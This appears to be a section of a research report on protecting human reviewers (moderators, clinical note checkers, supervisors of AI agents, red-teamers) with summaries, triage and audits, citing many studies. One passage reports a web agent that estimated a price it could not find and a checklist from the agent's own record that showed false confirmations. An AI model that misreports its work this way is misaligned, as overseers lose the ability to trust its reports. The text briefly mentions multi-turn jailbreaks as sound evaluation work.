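Fixed fields make the software look for a time and a place in every conversation, even if the rest of the chat seems friendly. They also set which details matter, instead of leaving that choice to the model. This is useful because different models rate the importance of the same details differently. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two graders using written criteria reached 0.66, but that comparison used different models and mostly different details.

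A structured summary can still miss things. The software might overlook message 31 and enter "none found" for the time, which a hurried reviewer could read as "there was none". The form also has no field for harms its designers didn't think of. If Ben had posted Ana's home address in message 20, the summary would have left it out. A field for other possible violations would help, but a platform can only find out how often the summaries miss something by having people read a random sample of full conversations.

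### Omissions in clinical notes

Omission is the most common error AI scribes make. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Few clinics can afford to have a person compare every note with its transcript, so developers often give this job to a second language model.

To test whether such a model can detect missing facts, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error was a removed fact in 298 copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202. They tried eight ways of asking a model to score the notes, and measured how often the flawed copy scored below the clean one, where chance would give 0.5. Across the eight methods, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

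Fox and colleagues think this is because an added fact gives the model something to look up in the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to check. The model did better when it had to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

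Fox and colleagues conclude that overlooking omissions more often than objective errors is probably a weakness specific to machines. They cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in notes and found that reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But the physicians could have caught few of either, so this comparison alone doesn't show that human review is a reliable safeguard.

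Moderators are also less able than doctors to notice what a summary omits. Doctors know that a note should mention allergies and medication, and they have usually taken part in the consultation. A moderator reading a summary of a chat between strangers has no memory of the conversation and little idea of what the summary should include. Fixed fields can provide some of that guidance, which is another reason to use them.

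Moderated content also differs from clinical notes. Patients mostly want to be understood, but people who break a platform's rules often disguise what they mean, so a summarizer can miss a coded threat that it would have reported had the threat been stated plainly. Clinical notes are also repetitive. In the notes that Fox and colleagues examined, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, so a reader could often recover a fact omitted from one sentence. A threat may appear only once in a long chat, so if the summary omits it, the reviewer has no other mention to recover it from.

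The weakness that Fox and colleagues found does not seem to depend on medical content. They cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models compared original and edited versions of non-medical documents and were also much worse at spotting deletions than insertions. A platform should therefore not assume that a second model will catch what the first one left out of a summary.

### Checking an AI agent's work

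An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms, and leaves a long record of what it did. People who check its work from a condensed version are in much the same position as a reviewer with a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such checking. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

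In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, collected a website's tuna appetizers in a file, and worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could read a description of each step, summaries of groups of steps, and screenshots. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the appetizer task, and ten of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

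The second study compared three condensed displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and an outline of the steps can hide a mistake within one of them.

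In the third study, the researchers compared the full record alone with the full record plus the checklist and linked text. New participants judged eight answers, four with each display, and had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Full record | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 (calculated) | 13 | 13 |
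| Seconds taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row is derived from the published averages. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the redesign only because they rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the full record. They also worked faster with the redesign, but were more confident when they missed an error. All of these estimates are rough because there were so few participants. Only the increase in confidence about missed errors has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and it barely does.

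The checklist may have caused the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants still saw a green tick. A structured summary of a chat could mislead a moderator in the same way, because a completed field looks like a confirmed fact. Quoting the user in the field, as in the "Saturday at six" entry, at least lets the moderator judge the user's own words.

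Moderators might do worse than these participants, who could use the web freely and often repeated the agent's task themselves. A moderator can check a summary only by opening the original, which the summary was meant to help them avoid.

### When reviewers see a verdict

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. A moderator who distrusts the software may still accept a wrong label because only 30 seconds remain for the item. Language models make over-reliance more likely because they write fluently and sound confident even when they are wrong.

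Anchoring is one way an AI verdict can sway even a careful reviewer. People tend to stay close to the first suggestion they see, so a reviewer who starts with the label "hateful" and looks for reasons to disagree may reach a different decision from one who starts with the post.

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) measured how far one-sided arguments shift people's judgments. The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write explanations arguing that each of 100 tweets was hateful, and others arguing that it was not. 2,400 crowd workers rated tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), some with explanations and some without. The table shows the average ratings with the shorter of two kinds of explanation.

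| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Arguments for "hateful" made raters more willing to flag harmless tweets, while arguments for "not hateful" made them less willing to flag any tweet. Wang and colleagues report that explanations misled people on roughly 20% of tweets. That figure is probably too high, because they counted every tweet whose majority verdict differed from that of an earlier group who saw no explanation. Each verdict came from only three raters, and two groups of three would disagree on some tweets even if neither saw explanations.

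Professional moderators were harder to mislead in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-five Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts without help, a third with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with coloured highlights that marked, for example, the target and the dehumanizing comparison. The highlights cut the average time per post by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the text of the rule, which most moderators read only when in doubt, made no difference.

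The display wrongly presented one post in ten as a violation. The moderators judged these posts about as accurately as they did without help. They resisted the errors better than Wang's crowd workers, possibly because they knew the policy well, could see the whole post, or were shown highlights, which contain no argument. However, the highlights came from human annotations, and the best program available at the time produced much less accurate ones. Highlights also reduced exposure by only about a second per post.

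*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of displays, using people who report illegal content. It analysed the choices of 450 people in Germany. Each saw a feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the section of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. A third of them had no AI help, a third saw one suggested section with a short justification, and the rest saw arguments for and against several sections, with none selected. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

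| | One suggested verdict | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw a single verdict chose the correct section less than half the time. Showing people arguments on both sides prevented many of these mistakes, even though the researchers had given the wrong section the strongest support. When the AI was right, the difference between the two groups was smaller and could be due to chance.

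Which display is better depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of cases in which it is right, the two displays give equal accuracy when

0.867p + 0.460(1 − p) = 0.820p + 0.740(1 − p)

which works out at p ≈ 0.86. Below that, people would make fewer mistakes with arguments on both sides, and above it with a single verdict. This is a rough guide, because people may learn to rely more on a system that is usually right. But human reviewers increasingly get the cases that software finds hard, which are the cases where its verdicts are least reliable.

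The arguments improved people's choice of law but not their choice of measure. When the AI had suggested a section that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw both sides still chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one verdict, though the difference was not significant. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the experiment can't show whether either display causes false alarms.

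An argument may be especially persuasive if it cites a rule. *Power Echoes* (2026) studied moderators who settled disputes between merchants and customers. AI suggestions reduced most of the moderators' biases in favour of merchants, but strengthened their tendency to side with merchants who claimed legitimacy. The moderators found the AI's cited rules credible.

Some moderation tools are built to give such reasons. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Reddit communities in which a language model tells moderators which rules a comment seems to break and how the system decided. The researchers checked by hand that the explanations matched the system's decision steps, which addresses Sun's worry about unfaithful explanations. But the system scored at best 0.72 out of 1 on communities it had not trained on, and when it decides wrongly, even a faithful explanation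 gives moderators reasons to accept the wrong decision.

### Which remedies work

Showing arguments or evidence without a verdict is the best-supported remedy for over-reliance. It prevented mistakes in the experiment on illegal content, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment the ratings hardly changed when people saw both sides. However, it takes longer to read. Wang and colleagues' longer two-sided explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end. If the argument for "hateful" comes first, a reader who stops halfway sees only that argument.

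The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, either accepting each verdict or calling for more research. The group that saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain accepted 32% of the wrong verdicts. The group that saw an explanation of the verdict accepted 39%, and the group that saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty accepted 36%. These differences were not significant.

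The certainty percentage itself may have had some effect. People used 63% of the verdicts with certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it. But these averages combine right and wrong verdicts, so they show that people were more cautious about low-certainty verdicts without showing that they judged better. There were also only eight claims, and the ones with low-certainty verdicts may have looked more doubtful regardless of the percentage.

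Warren and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether people check sources. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Moderators could probably check more summaries if the source passage opened in the same window, but these participants had up to five minutes per claim, far more than most moderators get.

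People opened less of the material when they had an explanation. Of those who saw only the verdict and percentage, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations. This is a mild concern for fact-checking, but a shield is supposed to let reviewers open less. The groups given explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, which is mildly encouraging. However, the documents in this study were harmless, and people may avoid opening a passage they expect to upset them.

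A platform could require reviewers to open the source passage before they decide. None of these experiments tested such a rule, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows how it could backfire. In that experiment, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. If reviewers had to open a disturbing passage only when they disagreed with the AI, they would have a strong reason to agree, so the rule should apply whichever way they decide.

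People who open a passage may still not read it properly. In the second agent study, some participants said they accepted a wrong answer because it came with supporting screenshots. Paying people more for accurate work had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but making staff distrust the software wouldn't necessarily improve their accuracy.

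The last remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgment before showing the AI's. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that making people think first can reduce over-reliance. They note that such designs often take more effort and are less pleasant to use. The remedy is hard to apply to shielded review because reviewers who judge from the original material lose their protection from it. If they judge from a summary instead, asking them first keeps the AI's verdict from influencing them, but they can still be misled by what the summary omits.

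As a reasonable compromise, the reviewer could decide from a structured summary and its linked passages before seeing the AI's label, then open more of the original if the label differs from their decision. This limits exposure to cases where it is likely to change the decision, but nobody has tested it with moderators. The label should come from a separate program that processes the full original. If the label is based on the same summary, the reviewer and the AI will both miss any threat the summary omits, and they may agree only because of that omission.

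## Choosing which items a person sees (triage)

Triage changes the mix of items in a reviewer's queue but leaves each item unaltered, unlike filters, rewording and summaries, which change what the reviewer sees of an item. Most of the items triage removes are harmless, so reviewers can end up seeing more harmful material per hour.

### How an item reaches a reviewer

Platforms usually start by comparing a new item with material people have already judged. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and looks it up in a list. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture. A match lets the software act without showing anyone the picture again. Matching can't find new material, which includes most text that an AI model has just written.

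A classifier then scores how likely each remaining item is to break a rule. Kath and colleagues describe systems in which small, fast models score everything and a large language model examines only the unclear cases, because running the large model on every post would be too slow and expensive.

Two cut-offs divide the scores into three bands. The software closes items below the lower cut-off without action, acts on items above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. Raising the lower cut-off shrinks the queue, but the software then closes more harmful items without action. Lowering the upper one spares reviewers more of the obvious violations, but the software then removes more harmless items.

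Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed cut-offs use reviewers' time badly. A score is an average over similar items, so it hides how much they differ. Suppose photographs of kitchen knives are nearly always harmless, but one in 50 comes with a serious threat. Their average score would be low, so the software would close them all. It might also send reviewers thousands of borderline, mildly rude comments, even though a wrong decision on those would do little damage either way.

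Fixed cut-offs also don't adjust to the number of available reviewers. Employees cited by Harrison Dupré say some of Meta's teams have shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. If the cut-offs stay the same when a team shrinks, a backlog builds up and harmful posts stay online while they await review.

Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a person only if the expected harm from relying on the software's best guess is greater than the harm from delaying other posts. The software estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it becomes more selective as the queue grows. This rule did better in simulations than rules that ignored the backlog. But Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right, and they don't account for the harm reviewers suffer from what they see. A platform could add that harm to the calculation, which would make the software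 less likely to send people very distressing items that it can already classify with confidence.

Meta's software ranks content in the review queue by how severe the potential harm is, how quickly the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. This gets the most dangerous posts removed sooner, but it also puts the worst material together at the front of the queue.

Grouping items saves reviewers from seeing the same thing repeatedly. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), automation lets the company act on identical reports together. Software can also group items that are similar but not identical. In *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022) had a person label 1,000 disturbing and 1,000 harmless images. Software then copied each label to unlabelled images that a classifier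 represented in nearly the same way. The software labelled 92.5% of the final set, so the person looked at about one image in 13.

Those labels were for training a classifier, where a few mistakes do little harm. In a live queue, one wrong decision would apply to every post in the group. The same video of a killing might appear in one post that celebrates the killing and another that reports it, so the software should group posts only if their captions match too.

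The last step is assigning each item to a reviewer. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes routing content to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Reddit's volunteer moderators choose from a shared list, so several people can open the same report. In *Modeling the Modqueue*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024) simulated teams working through 100 reports, with each moderator always taking one of the first two unfinished reports. In a team of ten, each moderator opened about 60 reports but completed only ten, so about six people saw each report.

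Showing each simulated moderator the items in a different random order cut duplicated reviews by 61% on average. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan warn that duplication may be much lower in practice, because their simulated moderators never took breaks and all started from the same list. Still, assigning each item to one person prevents needless exposure without hiding anything from the person who decides.

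### A worked example

Suppose an AI model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Triage software closes 96,000 of the outputs and sends the other 4,000 to people. For simplicity, it doesn't act on any automatically.

| | All outputs | Sent to people | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100,000 | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Prevalence | 1% | about 24% | 0.05% |

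The software finds 950 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and cuts the reviewers' work by 96%. But people still see those 950, so the team's total exposure falls by only 5%. A reviewer who judges 400 items a day would see about four harmful ones without triage and 95 with it.

An upper cut-off reduces the number of harmful outputs people see. If the software automatically blocked the 600 outputs with the highest scores, and 590 of them were harmful, people would see 3,400 items, 360 of them harmful. They would see 62% fewer harmful outputs, but the software would block ten harmless ones by mistake. Triage shields reviewers mainly through this upper cut-off, since the lower one mostly saves time.

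Mistakes by the software and the reviewers also add up. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful items they see, they catch 855 of the 950, which is 85.5% of the original 1,000. A team that checked only its reviewers' decisions would report a catch rate of 90% and overlook the 50 harmful items in the closed band.

### What an audit can find

The only way to learn about those 50 is to have people look at closed items. An audit sample is a set of items drawn at random for full review. If a share p of the closed items is harmful, the chance that a sample of n items contains no harmful ones is about

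(1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is 50/96,000, or about one in 1,920. A sample of 1,000 has a 59% chance of containing no harmful item at all. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the team needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 5,750

which is more than the 4,000 items in the main queue. (The formula ignores the fact that nobody draws the same item twice. Allowing for that lowers the number to about 5,600.)

An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that triage is working. If a sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the true share of harmful items could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It works because, if the true share were 3/n, the chance of finding no harmful items would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻³, or about 0.05.

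| Closed items audited | Chance of finding none of the 50 | Misses still possible if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 288 |
| 2,000 | 35% | 144 |
| 5,750 | 5% | 50 |

With 288 misses, the software would have found only 77% of the harmful outputs instead of 95%. Auditors who check 1,000 items and find no misses can't tell which of the two rates is correct.

Even a larger audit gives only a rough estimate. A sample of 5,750 would contain three harmful items on average. If the team found exactly three, its best estimate would be 50 misses in total, but the 95% range would run from about 10 to 146.

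The team can find more misses by sampling heavily just below the cut-off. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed items are among the 6,000 closed items with the highest scores. A random 1,000 of those would contain about seven. The other ten misses would be spread over 90,000 items that the classifier scored as clearly harmless, and a random 1,000 of those would have only about a 10% chance of including one. These confident mistakes may be the most worrying, since they can reveal a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognize. The team should sample both groups and weight each group's results by its size.

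Audits also give the classifier training data it would otherwise never get. Lykouris and Weng point out that software learns only from the items people review, so it receives no correction for harmful items it wrongly closes. Their system sends some posts to reviewers because labeling them would improve later decisions. It keeps at most one such post in the queue at a time so that collecting labels doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

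All these calculations assume that reviewers recognize every harmful item in the audit. That is optimistic when only one item in 1,920 is harmful.

### Rare targets and shifting thresholds

People tend to miss things that rarely appear. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, describe an earlier experiment in which people searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed considerably more weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did, mainly because their threshold for reporting a weapon had risen. Experience may not help much. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when fakes were rare.

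If the same applies to moderation, raising prevalence from 1% to 24% should help reviewers catch more of the harmful items they see, though other research suggests the opposite.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call some of the purple ones blue. They still did so when told that blue dots would become rarer, and even when paid to be consistent. The researchers found the same pattern with threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

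In one of the seven studies, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, which is closer to what triage does to harmful items. People became less likely to call a dot blue. By analogy, a reviewer whose queue fills with explicit threats may start to let vaguer ones pass.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues found that the two lines of research differ in whether people are told if each answer was right. They repeated the dot experiment with and without this feedback, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case.

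The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only their own answers. Someone who keeps answering "not blue" may suspect they are being too strict and answer "blue" more often. With feedback, the same person sees that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they answer "blue" less often.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether this holds for experts. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells. With feedback, both groups raised their thresholds for calling a cell abnormal when the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals raised theirs by less. Without feedback, neither group changed its threshold significantly.

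Part of this experiment resembles the introduction of triage. About half the participants did the feedback part first, which ended with 20% abnormal cells, and then judged a set with 50% abnormal cells and no feedback. They kept the high threshold they had just learned. The novices' threshold was 0.89, compared with 0.04 among novices who judged the same kind of set first. The difference was smaller for experts, at 0.55 compared with 0.37.

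| | Prevalence falls | Prevalence rises, as after triage |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on each item | Higher threshold, more misses | Lower threshold, more false alarms |
| No feedback | Lower threshold or no change | Higher threshold or no change |

*When experience does not promote expertise* points out that reviewers rarely get immediate feedback, because nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. The bottom right cell is therefore the best guess for a triaged queue. In the worked example, if the threshold of a reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate rose by a modest 0.3, the reviewer would catch 795 of the 950 harmful items instead of 855. Those 60 extra misses outnumber the 50 that triage causes.

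### How far these experiments apply

No published study appears to have measured moderators' thresholds before and after triage, and there are good reasons to doubt that these experiments apply directly to moderators. Most lasted about an hour or less, whereas moderators work for months with written rules and examples. Moderators also have little room to shift their standards when a rule bans a particular slur, but much more when it bans "dehumanizing" language.

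The effect that Levari and colleagues found also depends on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite later work that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also describe a leading explanation, that people judge each item by its rank among recent items and its position between the mildest and the most extreme. In a 2022 study, Levari greatly reduced or eliminated the effect by adding more extreme examples of the rare category.

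Under this explanation, the effect of triage is hard to predict because it changes both the range and the prevalence. If the software removes the most extreme violations automatically, a borderline threat may look worse because nothing more serious is left to compare it with. Closing the mildest items has the opposite effect, as does the rise in prevalence. A platform would have to measure the result, for example by giving reviewers the same borderline items before and after it changes the cut-offs.

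Simple accuracy figures can't show whether triage worsens reviewers' judgment. The 3,050 harmless items in the example queue are there because the classifier flagged them as suspicious. They might include medical photographs, news footage and posts that quote an insult to condemn it. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of ordinary posts will probably wrongly flag a higher share of these. The reviewer's sensitivity would then seem to fall after triage, even though only the items had changed.

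The research on rare targets applies most directly to audits. If reviewers get the audit sample in a separate queue, they will see hundreds or thousands of harmless items in a row and may miss the occasional harmful one. Mixing the sample into the main queue avoids this, as long as nothing on the screen shows which items the software closed.

### Limits on each reviewer's exposure

Platforms can limit what each person sees through daily caps, rotation between queues, assignment by preference and breaks from harmful material. No published trial appears to have measured how any of these affects moderators' health or accuracy, so the evidence for them is indirect.

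A daily cap spreads exposure over more people or more days without reducing the total. In the worked example, ten reviewers could clear the queue in a day, each seeing 95 harmful items. With a daily cap of 40 harmful items each, clearing it would take 24 reviewer workdays instead of ten. Each reviewer would reach the cap after about 170 items, less than halfway through the day, and would then need other work.

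The pattern of exposure may matter as well as the amount. Spence and DeMarco found higher distress only with daily exposure. If the exposure causes the distress, reviewing graphic material two days a week might be better than reviewing a little every day. A cap on the number of items per day could backfire by turning occasional exposure into daily exposure for more people.

Rotation gives people such days off, but their thresholds for flagging may not adjust right away. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, people who had received feedback on a set with few diseased lesions remained more cautious about reporting disease in the next set. A moderator who moves from a spam queue with few violations to a queue full of violence may likewise be too reluctant to flag at first. A short warm-up with immediate feedback might help,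 using items with known answers and about the same share of violations as the new queue.

Reviewers could also choose categories to avoid. A parent of young children might opt out of child abuse material. But the material still needs a reviewer, so if half the team opts out, the others see twice as much of it. Language limits the choice further. If only three people on a team read Amharic, they will get the worst Amharic posts whatever they prefer.

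Finally, the software can place harmless items between harmful ones. When items come in random order and 24% are harmful, the chance that a harmful item is followed by two more is about 6%, compared with one in 10,000 when 1% are harmful. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's simulation, where half the reports were toxic, moderators' longest run of toxic reports averaged about five.

Alternating toxic and harmless reports shortened the runs of toxic reports in some versions of the simulation. The runs grew longer when moderators also skipped reports that a colleague had already opened, because the skipped reports sometimes included harmless ones that would have broken up the toxic ones. The simulation counted toxic reports but did not model distress, so it can't show how much shorter runs would help moderators.

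Harmless items also take time to review. Halving the prevalence of harmful items in the example queue would mean adding 4,000 harmless ones, which doubles the work. Meta has done the opposite. It says its reviewers used to spend too much time on mild or clearly acceptable posts and now concentrate on severe, novel and complex ones. This makes better use of their skills, but it removes the easy items that used to break up the day.

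Adding the audit sample to the main queue would return some harmless items to it without creating extra work, because the team already needs people to check some of the closed items. Nearly all of these are harmless and easy to judge. An audit of 5,750 items would lower the queue's prevalence of harmful material from 24% to about 10%.

### When the severity score is wrong

Most of these limits depend on software that predicts how disturbing an item will be before anyone has seen it. If that prediction comes from the triage classifier, or from a model trained on the same data, it will often be wrong about the same items that triage gets wrong. A threat the classifier doesn't recognize gets a low score for severity as well as for breaking the rules. If a reviewer sees it anyway, perhaps because a user reported it, it appears without a blur or a warning and doesn't count towards the daily cap.

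*VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how models that interpret images can overlook a small detail in a crowded scene, or describe the objects correctly but miss what they imply. Some models refuse to assess sexual images. A triage system should therefore treat a refusal as a sign of possible severity, never as a score of zero.

Kath and colleagues cite research showing that text classifiers often flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and miss hatred that people express indirectly. These errors would undermine assigning items by reviewers' preferences, because a reviewer who asked not to see hatred against their own community might lose harmless posts about it and still receive veiled attacks. The same model may also rate a sentence as harmful with one prompt and neutral with another.

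Reviewers can correct some of the software's prediction errors by rating how disturbing each item was after they have judged it, which takes one extra click. The software can then count those ratings, instead of its own predictions, towards the reviewer's cap on disturbing material, and stop sending graphic items to someone who has already seen too many that morning. The ratings would also show which kinds of material the software underestimates. But they come too late to protect the reviewer from the item being rated, and a desensitized reviewer may rate a horrifying video as mild. Displaying the predicted score beside each item is riskier, because reviewers may rely on it and approve an item that the software has underrated.

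## Reviewing dangerous outputs of AI models

Red-teamers and safety evaluators judge what an AI model produces, often in response to prompts they wrote themselves, while platform moderators judge other people's posts. Filters, rewording, summaries and triage can help both groups, but red-teamers and evaluators base their judgments on different evidence, and some of their distress comes from parts of the job that shielding doesn't address.

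### How the work differs from moderation

A moderator decides whether a post stays up, while an evaluator usually wants to know whether a model refused, complied or did something in between, and what the user said to get that response. If a user asks for a racist joke and the model declines, the conversation contains abuse but the model has passed the test. If a summary doesn't make clear who wrote what, the evaluator could mistakenly record a failure.

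The user's intentions also matter. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which plays ordinary users as well as attackers. The paper argues that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when an attacker has tricked the model into producing it. A reviewer who sees only the model's answer can't tell which happened.

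Conversations can also be long. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks spread over several messages work well against many models. Such an attack may start with harmless questions, so a reviewer who reads only the last answer can see that the model failed but not how.

Finally, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In a test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Even 50 attempts can miss a rare failure. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts will produce none. Teams therefore need far more output than people can read, and Microsoft uses a program called PyRIT to generate prompts, run attacks and score the answers.

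Outputs that never leave the laboratory have no audience, so reviewers can postpone or skip them without leaving a harmful post online.

### Playing the attacker

Red-teamers think up what an attacker might want, write in that person's voice and keep trying until the model produces it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls this "interactional labor" and argues that employers should treat its effects on mental health as a workplace safety problem. Someone testing whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, may have to adopt the coded language of white supremacists. Unlike moderators, red-teamers help to make the harmful material they see, which could cause guilt and shame on top of the distress of seeing it.

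There is little direct evidence for this, and it is mixed. In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, which the paper cites, red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger and guilt about what they had done. They also felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. But Anthropic's own red-teamers reported feeling positive about the work in wellbeing questionnaires. Interviews can't show how common the problems are, and the results of a company's survey of its own testers may not apply to people with harsher tasks or less support.

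The rest of the argument relies on comparisons. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Red-teamers don't hurt anyone, so an experiment by Slater and colleagues is a closer parallel. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew was not real. They showed physical signs of stress, though less strongly when the learner communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that pretending to do harm is stressful in itself, but the experiment was too short to show the effects of pretending for months.

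*When Testing AI Tests Us* also draws its advice from other jobs.

| Profession | What it shares with red-teaming | What red-teamers could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing malicious characters | Thinking of the attacker as a separate person; using a separate computer profile for attacks; talking afterwards about how the role felt |
| Therapists | Facing a supply of harm that never ends | Varied assignments; seeing the work as part of a larger effort |
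| Conflict photographers | Documenting what they have witnessed | Tracking exposure like a dose of radiation; learning one's own warning signs; rituals before and after viewing |
| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Smaller images and no sound; paid peer supporters; news of safety features that came from their work |

The paper reports no new measurements and doesn't test these strategies on red-teamers. Some of the strategies have only modest support in the profession they come from. In one survey the paper cites, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. This doesn't show that the services fail, because people who feel worst are probably the most likely to seek help. Most of the strategies hide no material from the reviewer, so they are easier to justify on weak evidence than a heavy blur.

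Filtering or rewording can soften the model's answer, but the red-teamer still has to write the prompt. Software that writes prompts would remove more of the role-playing. But *When Testing AI Tests Us* warns that automation may leave people with the fringe cases that software handles badly, which could be more disturbing than what they see now.

AI companies acknowledge the risk. According to the same paper, OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of its external red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that red teams need mental health support and procedures that let people disengage. They don't report how often Microsoft's staff disengage or whether doing so helps.

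### Pay, training and time

Contractors with few such protections do much of the labelling and testing behind AI models. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. More than half of those given estimated times for their tasks felt that the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union campaigns on these issues, and its survey covered data work in general, not just work with harmful material.

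A well-designed shield could fail under these conditions. A reveal control is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to open the original, and a reviewer without proper training has little basis for rejecting a label the software suggests.

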